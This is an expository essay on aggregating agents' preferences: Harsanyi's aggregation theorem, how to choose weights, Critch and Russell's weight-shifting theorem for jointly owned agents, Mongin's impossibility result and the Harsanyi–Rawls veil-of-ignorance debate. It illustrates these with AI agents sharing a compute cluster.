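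Caradonna and Raines offer another reply to the charge that Harsanyi's choice of scale is arbitrary. Few scales pass their test for a common unit when preferences are varied enough, but von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities do. In the cautious agents' case, the test excludes the welfare scale, which is the square of their utility. But the logarithms behind the Nash product rule also pass, so the test doesn't fully justify Harsanyi's choice.

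Mongin (1994) extends the theorem to rules that cover many profiles, which makes it easier to compare with the results on the unweighted sum above. He argues that this answers at least one of Sen's major objections but concedes that several questions of interpretation remain.

The welfare problem matters less to a designer who only wants to combine the objectives of AI agents. If the designer trained each agent to maximise an expected total of reward, that total is already a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. The designer doesn't have to claim that it measures welfare, but still needs weights to combine the agents' utilities.

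### Fair lotteries

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond challenged Harsanyi's premise that the group's ranking must satisfy expected utility theory. Suppose agents A and B have equal claims to a processor that they can't share. Giving it to A is as good as giving it to B, but many people think it would be better to toss a coin, because both agents would have a chance. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this. If each agent values the processor at 1 and has a weight of 1, the weighted sum is 1 whether A gets it, B gets it or a coin decides.

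The conflict comes from a condition usually called independence, which says that mixing two lotteries with the same third one never reverses a preference. (This differs from Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives.) Compared with giving the processor to A for certain, tossing the coin moves half of the probability from A to B. If that is an improvement, independence implies that giving the processor to B is better than giving it to A. The same argument with the names swapped implies the opposite. Peitler and Schlag use this reasoning to show that the Nash product rule violates independence when lotteries are available. The product is 0 if either agent is certain to get the processor but 1/4 if they toss for it, since each agent's expected utility is then 1/2.

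A common reply is that the procedure is part of the outcome. If A getting the processor after a fair toss is a different outcome from A getting it through favouritism, the group can prefer the toss without violating independence. However, under Harsanyi's Pareto condition, the group can have this preference only if at least one agent cares about the difference. If A and B care only about processor time, the group cannot value fairness for its own sake.

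Another reply is that the preference for tossing coins is hard to act on. Once the coin has landed in A's favour, A is certain to get the processor, so a group that prefers a toss to a certainty has reason to toss again. It can avoid this by counting the chance that B had earlier, but then its ranking depends on the past as well as on the outcomes still available. I think people who value fair procedures could reasonably accept that drawback.

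Others reject the Pareto condition for lotteries while keeping it for outcomes that are certain. Suppose a coin toss gives one of two agents 11 and the other 0, while a safe policy gives each of them 5. Both agents prefer the toss, because they expect 5.5 from it. But one of them is sure to end up with nothing, so someone who cares about the final distribution may prefer the safe policy even though neither agent does.

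### Choosing the weights

Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises still has to find weights. The table applies several methods to the running example, first to P, Q and R alone and then with a new option, S = (40, 5, 1). The weights shown are for P, Q and R alone.

| Method | Weights for A, B and C | Best of P, Q and R | Best once S is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | 1/7, 1/4, 1/4 | P | Q |
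| Equal variance | 0.35, 0.59, 0.59 | P | Q |
| Common unit: Q in place of 1/3 P, 2/3 R | 3/2, 3/5, 3 | Q | S |
| Common unit: Q in place of 2/5 P, 3/5 R | 5, 5/7, 5/3 | P | S |
| Nash product optimum | 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 | Q | A lottery between Q and S |

**Equal ranges.** Relative utilitarianism adds utilities after the 0-to-1 rescaling described earlier. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived it from axioms in 1999. With only P, Q and R available, the sums are 2.00, 1.93 and 1.00. Adding S stretches A's range from 7 to 35, so each unit of A's utility counts a fifth as much. The sums become 1.20 for P, 1.59 for Q, and 1.00 for both R and S. Q now wins, although nobody's preferences have changed and the group does not choose S. Any new option that gives A more than 13 will make Q overtake P, provided it does not stretch B's or C's range.

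Peitler and Schlag prove that two versions of this rule follow from slightly weaker forms of Arrow's restrictions on information. Both versions assume that the group satisfies expected utility theory, strong Pareto and anonymity. In one version, the ranking must ignore preferences over unavailable options, and removing an available option must not affect the ranking of the rest if every agent finds it exactly as good as some lottery over the rest. Together, these conditions require the range to run from each agent's worst available option to its best. Adding or removing S can change the ranking because S is outside A's original range, whereas adding or removing an option worth (10, 6, 2) could not.

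In the other version, the ranking may depend on preferences over unavailable options, but not on which options are available. The range then covers every possible option. If S was always possible, Q beats P whether or not S is available. Both proofs need at least 2n + 4 possible options, which is 10 for three agents. With fewer than 2n + 1 possible options, other rules also satisfy the axioms.

The choice between the two versions matters most when there are few options. With only two available, scaling each agent's utilities to run from 0 to 1 gives every agent who isn't indifferent one vote, so the first version is majority voting. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example from Pearce that shows the danger. Under one policy, four children each get 1,001 toys and a fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Majority voting favours the extra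 toys by four to one. If the range also includes outcomes in which each of the other children dies, one extra toy is a tiny fraction of that range and the cure wins.

However, someone has to decide which outcomes count as possible. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who can tailor this list to each case could justify almost any choice. They recommend counting only the available options in bargaining and the full set of outcomes in public policy.

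**Equal variance.** Another method rescales each agent's utilities to have the same variance across the options. Unlike the range, the variance depends on the options between an agent's best and worst, but in the running example the results are the same, P at first and Q once S is added. The result can also change with the number of times each option is listed. If someone lists Q and R four times each under different names and P only once, Q overtakes P. Duplicates don't affect the equal-range method because they leave each agent's highest and lowest utilities unchanged.

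**A common unit.** Caradonna and Raines's test requires a change that raises every agent's utility by the same amount. With lotteries, this change can be a shift in probability. For example, replacing a lottery that gives P with probability 1/3 and R with probability 2/3 with the certainty of Q raises the agents' utilities by 2/3, 5/3 and 1/3. If we count that shift as one unit for each agent, the weights are 3/2, 3/5 and 3, and Q has the highest weighted sum, at 28.8, compared with 26.4 for P and 25.5 for R.

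Everyone also welcomes replacing a lottery of 2/5 P and 3/5 R with Q, which raises the utilities by 1/5, 7/5 and 3/5. With this shift as the unit, the weights are 5, 5/7 and 5/3, and P beats Q by 68.1 to 52.4. Both units pass the test, and Caradonna and Raines conclude that Harsanyi's weights are indeterminate because there are generally many such units. Relative utilitarianism is the special case in which everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes and the unit is a shift from the worst to the best. In this example, A and C disagree about both outcomes, and no shift among P, Q and R raises the three agents' utilities in proportion to their ranges.

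Once someone has chosen a unit, adding S doesn't change the weights. S wins under both units in the table because A's gain of 40 counts in full. That is reasonable if the unit measures how much is at stake for each agent, but troubling if it was chosen only for convenience.

Adding up benefits in dollars can favour a different option from scaling each group's benefits to an equal range. Peitler and Schlag describe a monopolist that sells to equal numbers of students and adults. If it charges the two groups different prices, students get a consumer surplus (the value they get beyond what they pay) of $10,000 and adults get $61,250. If it charges everyone the same price, students get $2,500 and adults get $80,000. The uniform price gives the higher total in dollars, $82,500 compared with $71,250. But suppose each group's range runs from no surplus to what it would get at the lowest possible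 price. Moving to the uniform price then lowers the students' share of their range from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults' only from 0.25 to about 0.33, so equal ranges favour charging the groups different prices.

The Nash product rule can also supply weights. Under Q, where A has 8 and C has 4, a small gain of ε multiplies the product by 1 + ε/8 if it goes to A and by 1 + ε/4 if it goes to C. Near Q, the product therefore ranks small changes in the same way as a weighted sum with weights of 1/8, 1/8 and 1/4 for A, B and C. With these weights, Q has a sum of 3, against 2.875 for P and 2.5 for R. The weights also rescale every agent's utility under Q to 1, which gives Q the highest minimum. On this scale, the utilitarian, maximin and Nash product rules all choose Q.

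The agreement between the weighted sum and the product rule doesn't independently support Q, since we had to use the product rule to find the weights. The two are also only guaranteed to agree if the product rule can choose lotteries. Once S is added, Q still has the highest product of the options that don't involve a lottery, at 256 to S's 200, but the weights taken from Q give S a higher sum than Q, at 5.875. If lotteries are allowed, the product is highest for one with about a 59% chance of Q and a 41% chance of S, which gives expected utilities of roughly 21.0, 6.8 and 2.8. With the weights taken from that lottery, Q, S and every mixture of them have the same sum. The weighted sum therefore permits choosing the lottery but can't rank it above both Q and S, which is Diamond's problem again.

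### What should an AI serving humanity maximise?

Harsanyi's theorem has also come up in debates about what an AI acting for everyone should do. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the LessWrong forum, applies it to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought more carefully. The post argues that if such an AI satisfies expected utility theory but does not maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, it could make a choice that is worse for every person.

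The argument also applies to an AI that has strong preferences about things nobody else cares about. Suppose everyone is indifferent between X and Y but the AI strongly prefers X. If we add to Y a tiny chance of something everyone wants, everyone will prefer Y, but the AI will still choose X. The post makes the same case against adding a term for equality to the AI's objective, on the grounds that people's own risk aversion already accounts for equality. That is unlikely to persuade anyone who would choose the safe policy of 5 each over the coin toss for 11, because they have already accepted that the group may overrule a unanimous preference between lotteries.

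A commenter on the post raises the utility monster, an imagined being that gains so much more from resources than anyone else that a utilitarian would give it almost everything. The author replies that the AI could multiply the monster's utilities by a small number. The theorem allows this, but it also allows the AI to do the same to anyone, and it doesn't specify when that would be right.

Another commenter imagines two agents, one of which wants at least 90% of the universe turned into paperclips while the other wants the same for staples. If they fought, each would have a 30% chance of winning. An AI that leaves neither agent worse off than fighting would has to prefer a lottery between the two outcomes to either outcome for certain, which expected utility theory forbids. One proposed solution is to toss a coin at the start and build the AI to serve the winner. Each agent then has a 50%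 chance of success, and the finished AI satisfies expected utility theory. The first commenter replies that this AI would not embody the agents' joint preferences, because the agents would have had to choose the lottery, and the coin and the AI would merely carry it out. The loser would also have a reason to try to shut the project down.

The theorem's premises are also harder to meet for humanity than for three agents on a cluster. People's actual choices often violate expected utility theory, they disagree about probabilities, and the post has to assume a fixed population with fixed preferences. Hänni lists an AI that acts for many humans among the theorem's possible applications, but he warns that it is far from obvious how, or whether, the theorem applies to some of the cases he lists. He also suspects that some groups may reasonably have preferences that they do not hold on behalf of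 any member, and the theorem's Pareto condition rules those out.

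## When the agents disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities. AI agents with different training data or sensors may disagree about how likely an outcome is. A rule that maximises a fixed-weight sum of their utilities can then choose a policy that every agent considers worse than an available alternative.

### Why fixed weights fail

Suppose, as in Diamond's example, that A and B both want a processor that they can't share, and each values it at 1. A thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.9, while B thinks it is 0.1. If they toss a coin for the processor, each expects 0.5. If they instead agree that A gets it if it rains and B gets it otherwise, each expects 0.9, because each is 90% sure of getting it. The weather doesn't affect what the processor is worth to either of them, so it matters only because they disagree about it.

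Suppose an AI system sees the weather and then decides who gets the processor by adding A's and B's utilities with equal fixed weights. As before, the sum is the same whoever gets the processor, so the system has no reason to honour the bet. If the weights are unequal, the same agent gets the processor whatever the weather.

Critch and Russell's *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) avoids the tie with an example in which a robot divides a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Giving the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour is worth 27 to each of them by their own beliefs. With fixed weights, the robot halves the cake if Alice has between one third and two thirds of the total weight, which gives each of them only 20. If she has less weight than that, Bob gets the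 whole cake whatever its colour, and if she has more, she gets it.

### The weight-shifting theorem

Critch and Russell prove that a jointly owned agent with a Pareto-optimal policy must give more weight, over time, to the owners whose beliefs better predicted what it has observed. Each owner judges the policies by its own beliefs at the start. For some set of starting weights wⱼ, the agent must always choose the action a that maximises

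Σⱼ wⱼ · Pⱼ(o) · Eⱼ[Uⱼ | o, a]

Here o is everything the agent has observed so far, and Pⱼ(o) is the probability owner j originally assigned to those observations, given the agent's earlier actions. The last term is the utility owner j would expect from action a after observing o.

In the rain example, the weights start at 1:1. If it rains, A's weight becomes 1 × 0.9 and B's becomes 1 × 0.1, a ratio of 9:1, so A gets the processor. If it stays dry, the ratio is 1:9 and B gets it. If it rains on a second day and neither has changed its forecast, the ratio rises to 81:1. If B has instead learned from the first day and now puts the probability of rain at 0.5, the ratio still rises, but only to 8.1 to 0.5, or about 16:1.

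The proof uses the fact that, if the owners can also choose lotteries over policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the utilities they expect at the start. To calculate each owner's expected utility, we multiply the utility expected after each possible observation by the probability the owner gave that observation, then add the results. The agent can decide separately what to do after each observation, so after rain it should maximise the part of the total that concerns rain. In that part, A's utility is multiplied by 0.9 and B's by 0.1, the probabilities they gave to rain. If the owners had the same beliefs, these factors would be equal and the weights would never change, which is Harsanyi's case.

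Desai, Critch and Russell proved the same result for what they call a negotiable reinforcement learning agent in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). They also built a simple version of this agent, which settled bets between its owners in this way.

The running example shows a possible drawback of fixed weights. Suppose A and B think there is an 80% chance that a network upgrade will finish by Friday, while C thinks the chance is 20%. The upgrade doesn't affect what policies P, Q and R are worth, and the cluster's operators will choose a policy after Friday. The starting weights are 1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C.

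| Observation | Weights for A, B and C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| None yet, or weights held fixed | 1 : 1 : 2 | Q |
| Upgrade finishes on time | 1 : 1 : 0.5 | P |
| Upgrade is late | 1 : 1 : 8 | R |

With fixed weights, the operators choose Q whether the upgrade is on time or late, which gives the agents 8, 8 and 4. With shifting weights, they choose P if it is on time and R if it is late. Based on each agent's own beliefs, A expects 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 5 = 10.6 from shifting weights, B expects 8.2 and C expects 4.2, so all three prefer shifting weights to fixed ones.

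In this example, fixed weights are wasteful when they lead to the compromise, but equal weights don't lead to it. With equal weights the operators would always choose P, and no alternative could improve on that for everyone, because A gets its highest utility from P.

### Why the loser would reopen the agreement

The rain bet is attractive to B only until it rains. After that, the agreement gives B nothing, while a new coin toss would give it an expected 0.5. B has the same reason to object to every later decision in which its utility counts a ninth as much as A's, including decisions that have nothing to do with the weather.

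The Pareto condition doesn't help A resist this demand. Both agents now know that it rained, and giving the processor to either of them is Pareto-optimal from this point on. The only reason to use weights of 9:1 is that the agents agreed to them earlier. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. Critch's earlier version of the work, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), adds that the formula ignores what each party could get by walking away. The original position also faces the problem of how to enforce an agreement that one agent regrets.

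An agent with fixed weights would remove this source of regret, but the parties could then miss the chance to make bets that all of them want at the start. Critch argues that they must accept shifting weights or give up such improvements. If they can't bind themselves, they may have to choose between an agreement that is efficient at the start and one that the loser of a bet will still accept later.

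They might avoid the choice by settling their disagreement first. If A is 90% sure of rain and B is 90% sure of dry weather, each should wonder what the other has seen. The theorem assumes that they have already done this, and that each knows the other's beliefs but still doesn't want to revise its own. This is a demanding assumption, because Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two agents who started with the same probabilities can't knowingly continue to disagree. Critch lists trading information as an open problem and suggests that one party might give up some weight in return for what the other knows.

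The shift itself is also odd, because rain is a good reason to trust A's forecasts more but is no evidence that A's objective matters more than B's. Critch points out that the agent behaves as if exactly one owner were right about both how the world works and which utility function to pursue, and as if each observation were evidence about which owner that was. He calls this reading "a bit unnatural".

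### Mongin's impossibility theorem

Critch and Russell keep the Pareto condition and give up a single set of beliefs for the group. Mongin proved in 1995 that a group generally can't have both. His theorem uses Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, which derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. Mongin (2015) explains the result in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, an essay he wrote in 1997. If the individuals and the group must all satisfy Savage's axioms, and the individuals' beliefs and utilities differ enough, the strong Pareto condition leads to a contradiction. A weaker version, which applies only when everyone has a strict preference, leads to a form of dictatorship, in which the group adopts one individual's probabilities or utilities.

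The rain example gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose the group must choose between giving A the processor if it rains and giving A the processor with an agreed chance of 0.8. In both cases, nobody gets it otherwise. A thinks the chance of rain is 0.9 and so prefers the first option, while B gets nothing either way. By strong Pareto, the group must prefer the first option too. If the agreed chance were 0.95, the group would have to prefer the second. Moving the agreed chance closer to 0.9 from each side shows that the group's own probability of rain must be 0.9. But the same argument with B in A's place shows that it must be 0.1. Under the weaker Pareto condition, the group can escape the contradiction by giving one agent a weight of zero, which makes the other a dictator.

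The weight-shifting agent escapes because it violates Savage's axioms, which require an outcome to have the same value in every state of the world. This agent values A having the processor nine times as much as B having it if it rains, and a ninth as much if it doesn't. Mongin reports that most writers would rather give up the Pareto condition than let the group violate the axioms. He thinks there is a more direct argument against the Pareto condition.

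### Is the agreement spurious?

Mongin calls a unanimous preference spurious when people hold it for conflicting reasons. He imagines a poor country whose citizens all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end the country's traditional way of life, and they welcome that. Others value that way of life and expect the bridge to leave it intact. Mongin argues that an outside body shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to build the bridge, because only the citizens' reasons could support building it, and those reasons conflict. He concludes that the citizens' preferences and reasons don't determine whether the bridge should be built.

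*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a starker example. Two gentlemen can fight a duel or back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is at least 85% sure he will win, so each expects a utility of at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from fighting, and both want the duel. But the sum of their utilities will be −4 whoever wins. The ordinary Pareto condition requires the group to prefer the duel, and an agent that followed Critch and Russell's formula with equal starting weights would arrange it.

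The strength of this objection to weight-shifting depends on who is choosing. Mongin distinguishes what people prefer from what they decide, and he accepts that a unanimous decision by citizens may have democratic authority even when their reasons differ. Two companies that knowingly sign a contract to bet control of a shared AI system have made a decision. The objection is stronger against a designer who only infers that A and B would both like a bet, because A and B haven't decided anything.

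### Restricting the Pareto condition

Gilboa and colleagues propose applying the Pareto condition only where beliefs agree. They call an option a lottery if everyone assigns the same probabilities to its outcomes. Their restricted Pareto condition requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. It doesn't apply to the duel, because the two gentlemen disagree about who is likely to win.

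They prove that, if every member and the group satisfy Savage's theory, this condition holds exactly when the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utilities (plus a constant) and the group's probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities. The second part is surprising because the condition covers only cases where the members agree about probabilities. The proof begins with an event that every member considers 50% likely. Each member is indifferent between getting a prize if the event happens and getting the same prize if it doesn't, so the group must be indifferent too, and must also consider the event 50% likely. The rest of the proof extends this to other events.

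The group needs two sets of weights, one for utilities and one for beliefs, and the theorem determines neither. If A's and B's beliefs get equal weight, the group puts the chance of rain at 0.5, but other non-negative weights could give any figure from 0.1 to 0.9. After it rains, the weights on their beliefs shift from 1:1 to 9:1, exactly as in Critch and Russell's formula, because any average of forecasts responds to evidence this way. The weights on their utilities don't change, so the group trusts A's forecasts more but gives A's utility no extra weight. The drawback is that the group will turn down bets that everyone wants. With utility weights of 1, 1 and 2, it chooses Q whether or not the upgrade is late.

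Even agreed probabilities can be misleading. Mongin describes two people who each draw a ball from an urn, look at it and put it back without telling the other. Suppose 10% of the balls are white and both people draw a white one. Each is asked how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Each knows of one white ball and gives a 10% chance that the other's was white too, so both answer 10%. But an observer who understands the set-up can infer from these answers that both balls were white, so the true answer is 100%. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian Social Aggregation with Almost-Objective Uncertainty*, object to the restricted Pareto condition on similar grounds. The condition can require a group to follow a unanimous preference that all its members would abandon if they pooled what they knew.

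The restriction may also be too strong, since it ignores every agreement about options whose probabilities are in dispute. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest respecting a unanimous preference if some single belief would justify it for everyone. The duel fails this test, because no probability makes both men more than five-sixths likely to win. The rain bet also fails when the alternative is a coin toss, since rain can't be both more and less than 50% likely. But it passes when the alternative is leaving the processor idle, because A and B would each gain from the bet at any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

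### Agents that reserve judgment

An agent may also be unsure of its own utilities. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, study agents that each have a set of utility functions and judge one lottery at least as good as another only if every function in the set ranks it at least as high. If A prefers X to Y and C can't compare them, the ordinary Pareto condition doesn't apply. Kurata and Nakamura add a condition called Pareto\*, under which the group must not judge Y at least as good as X if no agent does.

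They assume that there is a pair of outcomes that all the agents' utility functions rank the same way. They then prove that Pareto\* holds exactly when, for any choice of one function from each agent's set, some weighted sum of those functions (plus a constant) represents the same preferences as a function in the group's set. The group therefore can't become more decisive by discarding inconvenient combinations. If all the agents share one set of functions, Pareto\* and the ordinary condition together require the group to have the same set, apart from changes of unit and zero, so the group is undecided exactly where the agents are.

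That theorem concerns lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts. In Kurata and Nakamura's companion paper, *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), the agents have exact utilities, but each has a range of probabilities. Eric Danan and colleagues had already shown that such ranges make the ordinary Pareto condition easier to satisfy. Under that condition, the group can give every agent positive weight if their utilities are varied enough and their ranges share at least one probability. Kurata and Nakamura prove that under Pareto\*, the group can give positive weight to more than one agent only if those agents all hold the same single, exact probability.

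Their example has two politicians, Ann and Bob, who both accept any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 for an event. A reform would give Ann 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and Bob the reverse, while the status quo gives each of them 0. At a probability of 0.8, Ann expects 10 from the reform, so she can't judge the status quo to be at least as good. Bob can't either, because he expects 10 at a probability of 0.2. Under Pareto\*, the group therefore can't judge the status quo to be at least as good, although the reform lowers the sum of their utilities by 40 whatever happens. The agreement is spurious even though Ann and Bob have identical beliefs, because each relies on a different part of the range.

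Kurata and Nakamura's remedy is to apply Pareto\* only where the agents rank the relevant outcomes in the same way. The group can then give weight to everyone's utilities, but for every combination of one probability from each agent, it must keep some weighted average. If Ann's range were 0.6 to 0.8 and Bob's 0.2 to 0.3, the group could keep a single figure such as 0.5, which lies between any probability of Ann's and any of Bob's. But if both accept everything from 0.2 to 0.8, the group must keep that whole range, and it needs another rule to choose between options that the range leaves unranked.

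## One chooser behind the veil: Harsanyi's and Rawls's arguments

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem does not determine the weights. One way to find them is to ask what a self-interested chooser would pick without knowing which agent it would be. The economist William Vickrey described such a choice in 1945, Harsanyi developed the idea in the 1950s, and the philosopher John Rawls made it famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Harsanyi concluded that the chooser would maximise average utility, while Rawls concluded that it would protect the worst off.

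### The original position

Rawls used the original position to find principles of justice for a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution, property law and economy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the parties as acting like trustees, each trying to do as well as possible for the one citizen it represents. They compare conceptions of justice on a list drawn from the history of political philosophy, including several versions of utilitarianism, and must agree unanimously on one. They don't bargain or invent principles of their own. The agreement is final, and everyone who lives under it will know its terms.

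The veil of ignorance hides each citizen's class, talents, religion and aims in life, as well as the history and wealth of their society. The parties still know the general facts of economics and psychology. They also know that their citizens, whatever they want, will need what Rawls calls primary goods: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. The parties feel no envy and don't try to benefit one another.

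This ignorance makes their self-interest impartial. If agents A, B and C knew their places, A and B would support policy P and C would support R. When none of them knows which column of the table is its own, even a selfish agent has to consider how each policy treats all three. Rawls could have made the parties benevolent instead, but he would then have had to decide how much each cares about the others, and he doubted that a definite choice would follow. Because the parties have the same information and motives, one chooser can stand in for all of them, although critics dispute whether the result still counts as an agreement.

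Harsanyi's chooser is behind a thinner veil than Rawls's parties. It knows everything about the society, including what everyone wants, but not which member it will be. On the shared cluster, it would see the whole table of utilities, while Rawls's parties would not see the table and would have to choose a rule for someone else to apply to P, Q and R later. Rawls wanted the thicker veil because unjust institutions can shape people's desires. In a segregated society, for example, an observer who gave equal consideration to all desires would also have to count racist ones.

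### Harsanyi's impartial observer

*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) begins with a man who prefers capitalism because he would be rich under it. This is only a personal preference. It would be a moral judgment if he chose as though he had an equal chance of taking anyone's place in either system. On the cluster, the chooser therefore assigns probability 1/3 to being each agent.

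The chooser must also judge each place by the preferences of the agent who occupies it. To decide whether a student dormitory should serve a lot of fish, we have to ask whether the students like fish, not whether we do. When the chooser imagines being C, it must therefore rank the policies, and lotteries over them, as C does.

Finally, the chooser maximises expected utility. P is worth 1/3 × 12 + 1/3 × 9 + 1/3 × 1 = 7.33, Q is worth 6.67 and R is worth 5, so the chooser picks P. With a fixed number of agents, average utility ranks policies in the same order as the unweighted sum of utilities.

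This needs one more premise to supply the equal weights that the aggregation theorem lacked. C's preferences over lotteries fix the chooser's utilities for being C only up to a change of unit and zero. Changing the zero doesn't affect the choice of policy, because the chance of being C is 1/3 under every policy. But changing the unit can, since doubling C's utilities switches the choice from P to Q, as we saw earlier. Two equally impartial choosers could therefore disagree because they use different units for C's utilities.

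Harsanyi replies that the same basic psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. Anyone with your biology and life history would have your utility function, so comparing your utility with mine amounts to comparing two possible states of one person. He concludes that someone who knew the laws and enough about both of us could make the comparison without error. This requires the laws to determine how strong our preferences are relative to each other, as well as what we prefer. The reply is also much weaker for A, B and C, because their programmers could each choose any scale for their agent's rewards.

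Rawls raised a different objection, related to Sen and Weymark's doubts about whether such utilities measure welfare. He argued that these utilities reflect people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi answered that the gambles people accept show what matters to them. For example, he inferred that someone who pays $5 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000 attaches at least 1,000 times as much utility to $1,000 as to $5.

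### Rawls's argument for the worst off

The maximin rule for groups shares its name with a rule for individual decisions, under which a person who is unsure what will happen chooses the option with the best worst outcome. Rawls (1974) warns in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things". His difference principle resembles the rule for groups, but it applies only to economic institutions and measures how people fare by their primary goods. It permits inequalities only under the arrangement that does most for the least advantaged, and equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take priority over it.

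Someone behind the veil who followed the decision rule would choose as if they were certain to be the worst-off agent, and so would take R for its guaranteed 5. Rawls didn't recommend the rule for most decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it was rational under three conditions:

- The chooser has no basis, or only a very insecure one, for estimating probabilities.
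- The option with the best worst case guarantees enough that the chooser cares relatively little about getting more.
- Every other option could have a result that the chooser would find intolerable.

Rawls argued that the parties meet these conditions when they compare his principles with average utility. His principles guarantee everyone basic liberties, fair opportunities and a minimum income, while maximising average utility could mean taking any of these from some people to benefit others. Someone with serious religious convictions wouldn't risk the right to practise them for the chance of a higher income, and every party must allow that the citizen it represents may have such convictions. Rawls later said that the lack of probabilities plays only a minor role, so his argument rests mainly on what his principles guarantee and on the intolerable outcomes that the alternative could produce.

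Rawls denied that this makes the parties naturally timid. People who enjoy risks still buy health insurance, and a citizen who loves gambling might be born into a repressive society that forbids it.

The parties must also be able to keep their agreement, even if they turn out to be badly off. They cannot renegotiate it, and they may not accept a principle in the hope of breaking it later. Rawls argued that few people could willingly support a rule that sacrificed their prospects to make richer people even richer, so a party could not promise such support in good faith. He called these demands the strains of commitment. They depend on human psychology, so an AI agent trained to carry out any agreed policy might not be subject to them.

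Rawls's conditions do not obviously hold on the cluster. If the numbers in the table are utilities, the chooser can't be nearly indifferent to gains above R's guaranteed 5, because the possible gain from 5 to 12 is larger than the possible loss from 5 to 1. The numbers could instead be processors, with an agent needing at least three to finish its essential jobs and benefiting little from more than five. P is then intolerable for C, but Q, which gives C four, is not, so the argument rules out P without showing that R is better than Q.

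Rawls accepted a similar limit. He conceded that the maximin decision rule could not justify the difference principle against what he called restricted utility, which maximises average utility after guaranteeing basic liberties and a minimum income. If every agent on the cluster must have at least 3, restricted utility picks Q, and it picks R only if the minimum is above 4. Rawls instead defended the difference principle by appealing to reciprocity, the idea that better-off people should not gain at the expense of those worse off. Moving from R to Q gives A and B 3 more each and gives C 1 less. Rawls expected people in C's position to become resentful and withdraw from public life, even if their minimum was secure. That prediction needs separate evidence, and it is harder to believe when the loss is small.

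### Can the chooser avoid probabilities?

Rawls accepted that if the parties used probabilities without any evidence, equal ones would be reasonable, but he objected to using them at all. Harsanyi replied that a rational chooser can't avoid using them. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if she loses. It would be irrational to refuse both, and if you choose the bet on her winning, you are acting as if her chance of winning is at least 1/2.

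Harsanyi argues that someone who follows the maximin rule acts as if the worst outcome is certain or nearly certain. On the cluster, choosing R over Q would maximise expected utility only if the chance of being C were at least 3/4. If Q gave C 4.9 instead of 4, that chance would have to be about 97%. He sees no justification for such pessimism when there are three places and no evidence about which one the chooser will occupy.

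This shows that the maximin chooser doesn't behave like someone who assigns equal probabilities and maximises expected utility. Rawls could accept that, since he rejects expected utility for this decision. Peres (2021), in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, describes the dispute as a conflict between two rules for choosing under ignorance. Pierre-Simon Laplace's principle of insufficient reason assigns equal probabilities, while Abraham Wald's maximin rule compares options only by their worst case. Peres defends maximin on practical grounds, because it is simple enough for people with little information to converge on. That is weaker than claiming that every rational chooser must use it. Hubin (1980), in *Minimizing maximin*, concludes that Rawls's arguments don't establish the stronger claim.

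Harsanyi concedes that the difference principle often gives more definite answers than utilitarianism, because it depends less on interpersonal comparisons. Maximin requires us to compare the agents' levels of utility, but not their gains. Harsanyi doubts that more definite answers are an advantage, because he thinks rigid rules produce them by ignoring things that matter.

### Harsanyi's counterexamples

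In Harsanyi's best-known example, you can take a tedious, badly paid job in New York or an excellent one in Chicago, but you would have to fly to Chicago and the plane might crash. If you followed the maximin decision rule, you would have to stay in New York however unlikely a crash was, and you could never cross a street.

Rawls agreed that the rule is usually a bad guide. He defended using it in the original position because the parties there make one irrevocable choice that affects everything else they do, while people who lose an ordinary gamble can often recover and choose again. But irrevocability alone can't justify using the rule, because dying in a plane crash is irrevocable too. Rawls must also claim that the parties have little to gain above the guaranteed minimum, whereas the better job in Harsanyi's example is worth a great deal.

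Harsanyi also gives counterexamples to the difference principle itself. A doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. The drug would let one patient, who is otherwise healthy, recover fully, and would give the other, who has terminal cancer, a few more months to live. Harsanyi says that the difference principle requires treating the cancer patient, who is worse off, although the drug would do the other patient far more good. In another example, a society must choose between teaching higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, and giving a severely disabled person training that would bring only a trivial improvement. The difference principle again requires helping the worse-off person, however small the benefit.

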